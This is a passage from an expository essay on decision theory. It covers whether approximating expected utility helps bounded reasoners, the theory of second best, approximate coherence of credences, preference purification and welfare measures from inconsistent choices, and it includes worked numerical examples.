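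The advantage is only three percentage points, and more careful statistical methods designed for small samples might remove it. The rule is also less simple than it looks, because somebody has to know which clue is most reliable, and in this study a computer worked that out from the data. Moscati argues more generally that models built on simple rules of thumb are, like expected utility theory, too demanding for people to carry out literally.

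A more basic difficulty is that success needs a measure. Counting correct answers works for quizzes, where every mistake is equally bad, but often it isn't enough. Suppose a hospital has to choose between two rules for sending patients to intensive care, and 10 patients in every 100 are having a heart attack:

| | Heart attacks missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 6 | 4 | 10 |
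| Cautious rule | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The strict rule makes fewer mistakes, with 6 missed heart attacks and 4 false alarms, compared with 1 missed heart attack and 24 false alarms for the cautious rule. If missing a heart attack is m times as bad as a false alarm, the mistakes add up to 6m + 4 for the strict rule and m + 24 for the cautious rule, so the cautious rule is better whenever m is above 4. Nobody can tell which rule is better without comparing how bad the two kinds of mistake are, and adding up the mistakes this way is the same as ranking the rules by expected utility.

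Gigerenzer's side can answer that the hospital needs very little of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to do this. It only has to know that a missed heart attack is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, which few doctors would dispute. It doesn't need the exact value of m, let alone a ranking of every lottery over every outcome.

A cycle of preferences like those in Tversky's experiment is a failure according to the axioms even if it does no harm, but under Gigerenzer's standard of ecological rationality it matters only if people meet such series of gambles outside the laboratory and lose by them. Whether they should remove an inconsistency is therefore partly an empirical question.

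### Working to a limited number of decimal places

Limited thinking can also produce gaps in a person's preferences. This happens in one version of expected utility theory, which limits how precisely she can compare gambles. She values each outcome much as the traveller valued Bangkok, by comparing it with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. But she starts with probabilities in tenths, moves to hundredths if necessary, and stops at a fixed number of decimal places.

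Suppose a person wants to value $3,000, where the best outcome is $4,000 and the worst is nothing. Using probabilities in tenths, she finds $3,000 better than a 0.7 chance of $4,000 and worse than a 0.9 chance. Using hundredths, she finds it exactly as good as a 0.83 chance.

Now she has to compare a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. According to the independence axiom, she can replace the $3,000 with a 0.83 chance of $4,000, which gives her a 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.2075 chance of $4,000. This is more than 0.20, so she should prefer the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. But the calculation needs four decimal places, two for the odds in the lottery and two for the value of the prize.

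If she can manage only two places in all, she has to divide them between the odds and the prize. She can split the 25 per cent chance into 0.2 and 0.05. The 0.2 takes up one place and leaves one for the prize, so she values the prize there at between 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.05 takes up both places, so there she knows only that the prize is worth between 0 and 1. The whole lottery is therefore worth at least 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.14 and at most 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23. The range shrinks as she adds places:

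| Decimal places she can use | Value of a 25% chance of $3,000 | Compared with a 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | between 0.14 and 0.23 | she can't rank them |
| 3 | between 0.201 and 0.211 | better |
| 4 | 0.2075 | better |

Her preferences are transitive, and they are incomplete only because of the limit on her thinking. She can still rank simpler options, such as $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, because 0.83 is more than 0.80.

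Limited precision offers another explanation of a well-known violation of independence. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people two choices. In the first, 80 per cent chose a sure $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. In the second, 65 per cent chose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. A perfect maximiser who strictly prefers the sure $3,000 can't make that second choice, but a person limited to two decimal places can, because she has no preference in the second pair and has to pick something.

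To predict how often she picks each, the theory needs a further assumption. It could assume that her chance of picking the $4,000 lottery equals how far 0.20 lies along the range from 0.14 to 0.23. That is two thirds of the way up, so she would pick that lottery two times in three. If nine people in ten are limited to two decimal places and the rest can use more, about 62 per cent of the group should pick it, which is close to the 65 per cent observed. Limited precision could therefore explain the result, but nobody measured how many decimal places the subjects could use, and the match could disappear under a different assumption about arbitrary choices.

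If there is no limit on decimal places and she can eventually value every outcome exactly, her preferences become complete and the theory becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But the theory also allows for someone who can never value $3,000 more precisely than between 0.7 and 0.9, however long she thinks. So two people may both be unable to choose today, even though more thought would give only one of them a preference.

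Even the person who could close her gap may have good reason to leave it. If she works to four decimal places, she will learn that one lottery is better by 0.0075, which is worth as much to her as an extra 0.75 per cent chance of $4,000. That may not be worth the effort. She can't know this figure beforehand, but she can use her rough ranges to work out the most she could lose by choosing now. This is 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03 if she takes the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, and 0.06 if she takes the other lottery. If she wants to limit her possible loss, she has a reason to take the chance of $4,000, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did.

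## Is a choice pattern closer to expected utility always better?

Anyone who recommends expected utility theory as a target for people who will fall short of it assumes that a person does better by her own standards whenever her choices come closer to fitting a single utility function. This doesn't follow from the claim that a perfect fit would be best.

Economists call this difficulty the *theory of second best*, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold together, and if one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, an efficient market needs competition, and needs polluters to pay for the damage they do. A monopolist whose factory pollutes a river keeps output low to hold prices up, and so pollutes less than competing firms would. If a government breaks up the monopoly but lets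 firms go on polluting for free, it restores competition, but the extra output may harm the river more than it helps buyers.

The mathematics of second best also applies outside markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to abstract normative principles. Lawson (2022), in *The Epistemology of Second Best*, applies it to the pursuit of knowledge, and Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, to the errors of a single person. Besharov quotes Lipsey and Lancaster's warning against assuming that a situation in which more of the conditions hold is "necessarily, or is even likely to be, superior".

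### Errors that cancel

Suppose a woman can pay $120 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000. She values every dollar equally for sums of this size, so she should decline, because her average loss without insurance is only $100. But she makes two errors. She treats the 1 per cent chance as 2 per cent, and she is impatient, so she halves the value of any later benefit, including the insurer's payment. She therefore values the cover at 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.5 = $100 and rightly declines. If an adviser corrects only her impatience, she values the cover at $200, buys it and loses $20 on average.

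Curing only the other error isn't safe either, as a cheaper policy shows:

| | What the cover seems worth | Premium of $120 | Premium of $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | $100 | declines | buys |
| Both errors | $100 | declines | buys |
| Overestimates the chance only | $200 | buys | buys |
| Impatient only | $50 | declines | declines |

Each correction is harmless at one price and costs her $20 at the other.

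This happens only because both errors affect the same choice. If she overestimated the chance of burglary and was impatient only about her pension, an adviser could correct either error without affecting the other. But two errors often affect the same decision. In Besharov's example, people who care too little about the future save too little for retirement, but overestimating what they will need may lead them to save more. He adds that even correcting every known error can backfire if others remain unknown.

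Errors may still be worth correcting, since the theorem shows only that a partial correction isn't guaranteed to help, not that it usually harms. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that when neither the optimum nor the best compromise is achievable, the best policy, under quite general assumptions, is to meet whichever of the optimum's conditions one can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. A sensible adviser would check how a correction affects the final choice, which is easier for an insurance policy than for a client's life as a whole.

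What counts as an error is also open to question. Treating a known 1 per cent chance as 2 per cent departs from expected utility theory, but impatience breaks none of its axioms. Besharov thinks the case for correction is strongest when someone is wrong about what will happen. It is weaker for impatience, because it seems arbitrary to say that a person's preferences at one time represent her interests better than those at another. And there is no reason to change a supposed bias if it is part of what she really wants.

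### Correct odds and worse choices

In prospect theory, two distortions affect choices under risk. People give small probabilities too much weight, and they become less sensitive to gains and losses as the sums grow. For example, winning $1,000 seems less than ten times as good as winning $100, and losing $1,000 seems less than ten times as bad as losing $100. *Second-best probability weighting* (Herold and Netzer, 2023) proves that, in its model, the first distortion can compensate for the second.

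Suppose a man is offered a bet with a 10 per cent chance of winning $1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $100. On average, the bet gains him $10. If he values gains and losses by their square roots, the win is worth about 31.6 to him and the loss is worth −10. If he uses the correct probabilities, the bet's value to him is 0.1 × 31.6 − 0.9 × 10, or about −5.8, and he refuses it. If he treats the chance of winning as 25 per cent and the chance of losing as 75 per cent, its value is 0.25 × 31.6 − 0.75 × 10, or about 0.4, and he accepts.

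Suppose an adviser teaches him to see the odds correctly. For bets of this kind, he now maximises expected utility, with the square roots as his utilities, and satisfies all four axioms. But if he wants as much money as possible on average, he chooses worse than before, because he is maximising the wrong utility function.

Herold and Netzer measure success by the expected number of offspring, which few people would adopt as their standard. They argue that evolution could have left people with both distortions because it is much more likely to make small changes than a complete redesign. They also find that the two distortions rarely cancel exactly. Their proof is about a model and doesn't show how closely the distortions cancel in actual people, so it would be rash to stop explaining odds to patients or investors because of it.

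### Two ways to measure the distance

To say that one person is closer to the ideal than another, we need a measure of distance. Some measures, such as the critical cost-efficiency index, are based on how much money a person could lose through her inconsistency. Others are based on the smallest change that would make her consistent. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares both kinds for *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability.

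Counting the preferences people must reverse to become consistent can rank them differently from measuring how much money a dealer could get from them. Suppose Anna has cyclic preferences among three houses and would pay $1,000 for each swap to a house she prefers. Ben has one cycle among three teas and another among three biscuits, and would pay 10 cents for each such swap. Anna has to reverse only one preference to become consistent, while Ben has to reverse two. But if they take each offer as it comes, a dealer could get $3,000 from Anna by leading her once round her cycle, and only 60 cents from Ben by leading him once round each of his.

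Counting reversals weights every preference equally, whereas the money measure gives more weight to preferences a person would pay more to act on. Someone who wants to know how much Anna has to rethink should count reversals, and someone worried about her savings should use the money measure. The money measure also needs a convention, because a dealer could take Ben through his cycles repeatedly until he had lost more than Anna. For credences, the usual solution is to divide the loss by the total amount at stake.

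### Staffel's defence of approximation

The most developed defence of approximation, the philosopher Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), concerns beliefs. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel's two main claims are that rationality comes in degrees and that people who can't be ideally rational should try to approximate the ideal. She looks for something valuable that people can have in full only by being coherent, and then for a measure of distance from coherence on which they get more of it as they get closer.

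Accuracy is one such value. With Glauber De Bona, Staffel proved that, for suitable measures, moving a person's credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate whatever happens, and also reduces how much she could be made to lose. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates this with Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. Joshua thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and for one that pays $1 on tails. If he sells both, he collects 40 cents and must pay out $1, so he is certain to lose 60 cents, or 30 cents per dollar at stake.

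We can score his inaccuracy by summing the squares of his errors. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the score is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.68. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Halfway there, at 0.35 and 0.35, the score falls to 0.545 and his certain loss halves. At 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the certain loss disappears.

Konek objects that Joshua may know more than this. Suppose he knows that the coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, and must choose between two bets. The safe bet pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, for an average of 3.8. The bold bet loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails, for an average of 4.6. The bold bet is the better choice, and he will take it if the credence he relies on for heads is below one third.

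| Credence in heads, in tails | Certain loss per dollar at stake | Average payoff if he relies on his credence in heads | Average payoff if he relies on his credence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | $0.30 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.35, 0.35 | $0.15 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.2, 0.5 | $0.15 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua moves straight to 0.5 and 0.5, he becomes coherent but is certain to pick the worse bet. If he moves towards 0.2 and 0.8 instead, his certain loss shrinks just as fast and he never chooses worse than before. So two changes can reduce the measured distance equally even though only one of them makes his choices worse.

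This doesn't refute Staffel's result, which guarantees only that *some* way of becoming less incoherent brings benefits. Konek acknowledges that Staffel also says her theory evaluates people's credences and isn't meant to tell particular people how to change them. He proposes to repair the practical half of her argument by measuring how far the choices based on a credence fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions a person might face. He argues that some move towards coherence is then sure to improve both accuracy and choices, provided the measures of the two are similar enough, a condition he doesn't fully defend.

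Comparisons between people are even less secure. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, imagines two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias who toss it once and revise their credences in the same way. Depending on how the coin lands, the one who was more coherent before the toss can be less coherent after it. Babic thinks judgements about who is more rational shouldn't depend on this kind of luck. His argument assumes that both people revise by the standard rule for coherent people, but De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that this rule isn't defined for incoherent credences, so someone close to the ideal can't always copy what an ideal person would do.

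### From beliefs to preferences

The most important part of these results about credences doesn't carry over to preferences. How the coin lands makes some credences more accurate than others, but no similar event shows that Cardiff was better than Bangkok. Without an equivalent of accuracy, the only remaining guarantee is about losses to a dealer, and Joshua's case shows that those losses can have little to do with choosing well.

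A person's deeper values might take the place of the facts, but then the way she becomes consistent matters a great deal. Suppose a woman buying a car compares prices first and looks at safety only if the prices are equal. Her preferences are transitive, but she would accept a far more dangerous car to save a dollar. She could improve the rule by ignoring price differences of less than $1,000. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives an example in which this improvement produces a cycle:

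| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

With the looser rule, she chooses A over B and B over C, because the prices in each pair are close and the more expensive car is safer. But she chooses C over A, because C is $1,200 cheaper.

Suppose each star is worth $1,000 to her, though she has never worked this out. Then A is better than B by $1,100, B is better than C by $700, and A is better than C by $1,800. The strict rule gets all three choices wrong, while the looser rule gets only the last one wrong, so the looser rule serves her values better even though its choices are cyclic and the strict rule's are consistent.

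Reversing any one of the choices would remove the cycle, as with the traveller's three cities. If she reverses the choice between A and C, all her choices are right, but if she reverses either of the others, she has two wrong choices instead of one.

A defender of the theory can reply that she would do best by putting a price on safety, which would also make her consistent. That is true, but the improvement would come from learning what a star is worth to her. The cycle is useful mainly as a warning. If she has a true ranking of the cars, at least one of her choices must go against it, and noticing this gives her a reason to think about how much she values safety.

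### Filling gaps at random

Gaps in a person's preferences are a special case, because she can always remove them without learning anything. The woman choosing between law and the clarinet could do this by picking any weight for security between 0.4 and 0.6. Each $10 of salary adds 0.1 to the clarinet career's security score. If she draws a weight of 0.55 from a hat, law scores 0.4 higher, and she would turn down the clarinet career even with a $70 raise. If she draws 0.45, she would take the clarinet career even for $80 less. A measure that counts unranked pairs would show the same improvement either way, although her values support neither career better than they did before the draw.

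Using a single weight from the permitted range at least respects every preference she already had, but filling the gaps one pair at a time may not. Suppose she tosses a coin for each pair she can't rank, and ends up preferring law to the clarinet career with a raise, and the clarinet career without a raise to law. She now meets the theory's completeness condition, but she still prefers the raise to no raise, so her preferences form a cycle that violates transitivity and that a dealer can exploit.

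An arbitrary ranking saves her from reconsidering the same question and makes her easier for others to predict. But she could get much the same benefits from a habit, such as taking the first acceptable job that comes up, without treating the result as a discovery about what she cares about.

The difference matters if her gap was due to ignorance. She might learn from a month with an orchestra how much she minds an uncertain income, and she has a reason to try it as long as she is unsure how much weight she gives to security. If she treats a weight of 0.55 as settled, she loses that reason and may turn down the one experience that could have helped her learn which career she prefers.

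## Can a person's true utility function be recovered from inconsistent choices?

We could tell which of the car buyer's choices were wrong only because the example stipulated that she valued a safety star at $1,000. An adviser to a real buyer has only her choices and what she says about them. If these conflict, he needs a way to work out which express what she cares about.

When a person's choices are inconsistent, economists usually assume that she has coherent preferences underneath. They describe the errors that stop her from acting on those preferences, then work out what she would choose without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on it in *Nudge*, their book about helping people decide better by changing how options are presented. For them, a bad decision is one that a person would not have made with full attention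 and "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and complete self-control".

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this method but accept that it works in some cases. Rival energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and when the tariffs are complicated, households often fail to choose the cheapest. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an observer can safely call this a mistake. The method is more controversial when the observer has no independent ranking, such as price, for checking a person's choices.

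### Correcting a patient's answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, apply the method to measuring utilities. In their main example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered questions about hypothetical treatments. They use prospect theory to explain her answers and expected utility theory to choose her treatment.

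Suppose she first said that 14 more years of life for certain would be as good as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. But when asked what chance of the 40 years would make the gamble as good as a certain 14, she said 70 per cent. If 40 years has a utility of 1 and immediate death 0, 14 years has a utility of 0.5 according to her first answer and 0.7 according to her second.

Prospect theory can explain the conflict. With the typical figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, people treat an even chance of a gain as if it were 0.42, so her first answer implies a utility of 0.42. The second question starts from the 14 years, so she thinks of them as already hers. If their utility is u, the gamble offers her a gain of 1 − u and threatens a loss of u. She treats the 70 per cent chance of gaining as 0.53 and the 30 per cent chance of losing as 0.33, and she minds a loss 2.25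 times as much as she likes an equal gain. Since she is indifferent,

0.53 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.33 × u,

which also gives a utility of about 0.42. Real answers rarely agree this neatly, but Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their correction removed the discrepancies between the two kinds of question in an experiment.

However, the correction can lead a doctor to choose a treatment that both of the patient's answers imply she would refuse. Suppose the doctor can either give her 14 years for certain or perform an operation with a 45 per cent chance of 40 years and a 55 per cent chance of immediate death. The operation has an expected utility of 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the 14 years, so under the correction he should operate. But her first answer implies that she would want at least a 50 per cent chance of the 40 years, and her second at least 70 per cent.

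The doctor can justify operating only if the patient's attitudes to risk and loss are errors. Infante and colleagues doubt that they are. The questions stated the odds, and she would have repeated them correctly if asked. She seems to have misjudged them only when her answers are compared with those of someone who maximises expected utility. In Buchak's theory, giving an even chance a weight of 0.42 is a cautious attitude to risk rather than an error.

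Bleichrodt and colleagues propose the correction only for cases where nobody can interview the patient again and let her reconsider. They admit that the existence of "true underlying preferences" is controversial and say that assuming them is the best they can do with poor data.

Interviews may not reveal a true preference either. When Savage reconsidered his answers to Allais, he asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, and reversed his choice between the two low-probability gambles to match. If he had trusted that choice instead, he would have reversed his other choice. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think the order in which he happened to reflect led him to the uniquely correct answer.

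They don't object to a more modest use of the correction. A researcher who maps unemployment has to assign everyone one home address, including people with two homes, but she doesn't claim to have discovered which is their true home. Similarly, a doctor who thinks he should maximise expected utility on his patients' behalf can adjust their answers to fit the theory. This seems reasonable when he has to decide somehow, as long as he doesn't think he has discovered what the patient really wanted.

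### What remains without the errors

According to Infante and colleagues, preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how hunger or the wording of a question influences a choice, but they have not found a process that would produce coherent preferences if these influences were absent. We can't assume that slow, deliberate thinking, the most obvious candidate, can rank every option by itself, because it probably evolved to support faster, automatic thinking.

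Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and an apple when the apple is at the front. The position of the food doesn't affect his health or pleasure, so it seems that one of these choices must be a mistake, and that the manager should arrange the food to lead him to the right one.

Infante and colleagues consider a customer who is drawn to whatever is at the front of a food display, and ask what he would choose if he had perfect attention, memory, knowledge and self-control. He would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. But these facts might not settle which food was better for him, and he would still feel drawn to whatever was at the front. It is hard to see what principle of reasoning he would break by acting on that feeling. If we removed the display's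 influence, he might have no preference left.

If rationality required complete preferences, this perfect reasoner would have to make up a preference wherever he lacked one. That still wouldn't tell the manager what the actual customer wants, because a person can lack a preference he ought to have, and there may be no fact about which preference he ought to form.

Hausman doesn't think sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, but he thinks we can sometimes identify what a person really prefers without imagining an inner agent. If the customer generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we have good evidence that he prefers the apple.

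Infante and colleagues answer him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). They imagine a customer who also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets eating the cake, but in the cafeteria he would regret not having brought enough money to buy it. To prefer his judgment at the mirror, we have to assume that he weighs these things better there.

This argument is convincing for someone who sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes regrets the apple. But if a man regrets the cake every evening and never regrets the apple, it seems reasonable to conclude that he would rather eat the apple. Even so, the manager has learned only how the man ranks two foods, which is far from a complete utility function.

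Hausman also suggests asking people for their preferences in a setting that doesn't bias them. Infante and colleagues reply that researchers often can't identify such a setting. In preference reversal experiments, for example, neither choosing between bets nor pricing them is obviously the biased method.

A defender could claim only that people's preferences *ought* to be coherent, and give up the claim that people have hidden preferences. Purifying someone's preferences would then mean finding the coherent set closest to the ones they have. This avoids positing an inner agent, but several coherent sets may be equally close, as they are for the traveller with cyclic preferences among three cities.

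### Ranking only where choices agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to assess people's welfare without assuming hidden preferences. In their approach, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. The cafeteria customer sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the apple, so neither is better for him. But if he never takes a stale roll when the cake or the apple is available, both are better for him than the roll. Where his choices conflict, a planner has to "live with whatever ambiguity remains", in words quoted by Infante and colleagues.

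A ranking of this kind can't contain a cycle, as long as the person picks something from every menu. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, she couldn't choose anything from a menu of just those three.

Suppose the traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff, but chooses Cardiff when all three are available. She never chooses Bangkok when Cardiff is available, or Amsterdam when Bangkok is, so Cardiff ranks above Bangkok and Bangkok ranks above Amsterdam. But she has chosen each of Cardiff and Amsterdam when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other. The resulting ranking is incomplete. It is also intransitive, since transitivity would put Cardiff above Amsterdam, so even a set of utility functions can't represent it.

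The rule is cautious, but a single mistake can remove a comparison. If the customer takes the stale roll once because he is looking at his phone, the rule no longer ranks the roll below the apple. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest ignoring choices that people make when something impairs their ability to take in information or carry out a decision.

Ignoring choices can add comparisons to the ranking but can't remove any, because fewer choices are left to conflict. If the manager ignored every choice that the customer made with the cake in front, the apple would rank above the cake. He needs independent evidence about which choices to ignore, or he could pick them to get whatever answer he likes.

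### Finding choices to ignore

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting this evidence. It calls a choice *improvable* if someone who had the same information as the chooser, fully knew the chooser's aims and could pursue them perfectly would have chosen differently.

In their main experiment, 999 people chose between gambles. One question offered $25 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $30. Another divided both probabilities by five, offering a 20 per cent chance of $25 or a 16 per cent chance of $30. The independence axiom requires the same choice in both questions. Among subjects who described each gamble before choosing, 74 per cent of choices favoured the safe option when it was certain. That share fell by 15 percentage points when the researchers reduced both probabilities.

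The first test checked whether subjects understood the question. They filled in a table with the odds and prizes of each option, and a choice counted as improvable if the table was wrong. The second test counted a choice as improvable if the subject rated her confidence in it below 50 out of 100. The third used riskless questions, such as whether to take $25 or "0.8 × $30", much like Oprea's mirrors. If people showed the same pattern of choices there, where it could only be a mistake, the test classed the pattern as a mistake in the risky questions too.

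| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% chose the certain sum when their tables were right, and 67% when they were wrong | Misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution |
| Confidence | 78% chose the safe option when more confident, and 43% when less confident | The bold choices are the suspect ones |
| Riskless questions | 64% chose the plain sum over the one they had to calculate | The cautious choices are the suspect ones |

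The tests also disagreed about independence. Among the more confident choices, the fall between the two kinds of question was 19 points, larger than average. But a fall of 14 points also appeared in the riskless questions, which suggests that the fall is a mistake. A planner who kept only the confident choices would conclude that people really are cautious and reject independence, while one who relied on the riskless questions would conclude the opposite about the same people.

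Bernheim and colleagues then found problems with both of these tests. They asked 600 new subjects why they weren't fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the option they picked was risky, which doesn't mean they decided badly. Subjects gave a top reason that did suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options, only 22 per cent of the time. In the riskless questions, the matching pattern was much weaker among people who understood that no risk was involved. The test of understanding was more trustworthy, but it missed about a quarter of the plain errors in the riskless questions.

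Even a perfect test might not help the cafeteria manager. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence can ever show that a person has the wrong aims. If a customer knows everything about how sugary drinks or cake affect his health and still thinks they are worth it, no further fact will prove him wrong.

### Valuing opportunity

In 2004, Robert Sugden proposed the *opportunity criterion*, which does not depend on what people really prefer. Under this criterion, more opportunity to choose is better, whether or not people's choices are consistent. A cafeteria that offers cake and apples gives the customer more opportunity than one that offers only apples. Infante and colleagues point out that people who know their choices depend on context may still want public officials to respect those choices.

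This standard is attractive for governments and cafeteria managers, but it doesn't help the customer decide what to eat. It also doesn't help the doctor, whose patient can't choose for herself. And some menus can't be ranked by their contents alone. For example, we can't say whether cake and apples offer more opportunity than cake and soup.

People who build AI systems face a similar problem when they try to infer human values from choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject expected utility as a model of the values that AI should serve. They argue that a utility function leaves out values that people can't measure on one scale, that preferences don't capture the meaning of the values behind them, and that rational people need not maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social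 roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Developers would then not need to find each person's true utility function, but people would still have to settle their disagreements about the standards.

### Goodness instead of preference

The axioms may describe how good things are rather than what people prefer. Wedgwood argues for a view of this kind in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* He doubts that anyone has the complete ranking the theorem needs, because the ranking must cover infinitely many options and a human mind can hold only finitely many preferences.

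Wedgwood also doesn't think that a rational person's preferences must be coherent in the way the axioms require. Preferring something could mean liking it more, but people often have mixed feelings and like each of two things more than the other in different ways. It could also mean choosing it, but what a person chooses can depend on what else is available. His example is a choice between the army and the church, much like the one between law and the clarinet. Either career is acceptable at first. If the person is also offered the army career with an extra $500, the original army career is no longer acceptable, but the church still is. She then prefers the church to the original army career, although she didn't before.

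A preference could also be a judgement that one option is better, but the option a person thinks is probably better is not always the one she should choose. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is better than B by 1 unit, and a 40 per cent chance that B is better than A by 10 units. She thinks A is probably better, yet she should choose B, because B's possible advantage, weighted by its probability, is 0.4 × 10 = 4, while A's is only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. In Wedgwood's view, she should be guided by *expected goodness*, the average of how good an option might be, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is.

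Expected goodness satisfies transitivity and independence for the same reason that expected utility does. But it ranks options entirely by the woman's beliefs about what is good, which makes her preferences irrelevant. An adviser would have no reason to look for a utility function behind her choices, except as evidence of those beliefs.

This view has trouble with risk. Wedgwood accepts that, for any ordinary kind of good, a rational person may take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201. He therefore needs a special kind of goodness, which he calls *choiceworthiness*, whose expected value a rational person always maximises. But we can't use choiceworthiness to show that it is irrational to take Allais's sure million and then the riskier long shot, unless we can measure it without first deciding which choices are rational.

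Wedgwood also doesn't think that choiceworthiness is always completely ordered. In his example, neither the army nor the church is more choiceworthy, but they aren't equally choiceworthy either. When the better-paid army career is available, the church is more choiceworthy than the original army career. This ranking is incomplete and depends on which options are available, whereas an option's utility in von Neumann–Morgenstern theory doesn't depend on the other options.

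Dorr and his colleagues think every comparison is completely ordered, so they would reply that choiceworthiness must be too. But if the person choosing between the army and the church doesn't know the ranking herself, an adviser can't learn it just by watching her choose.
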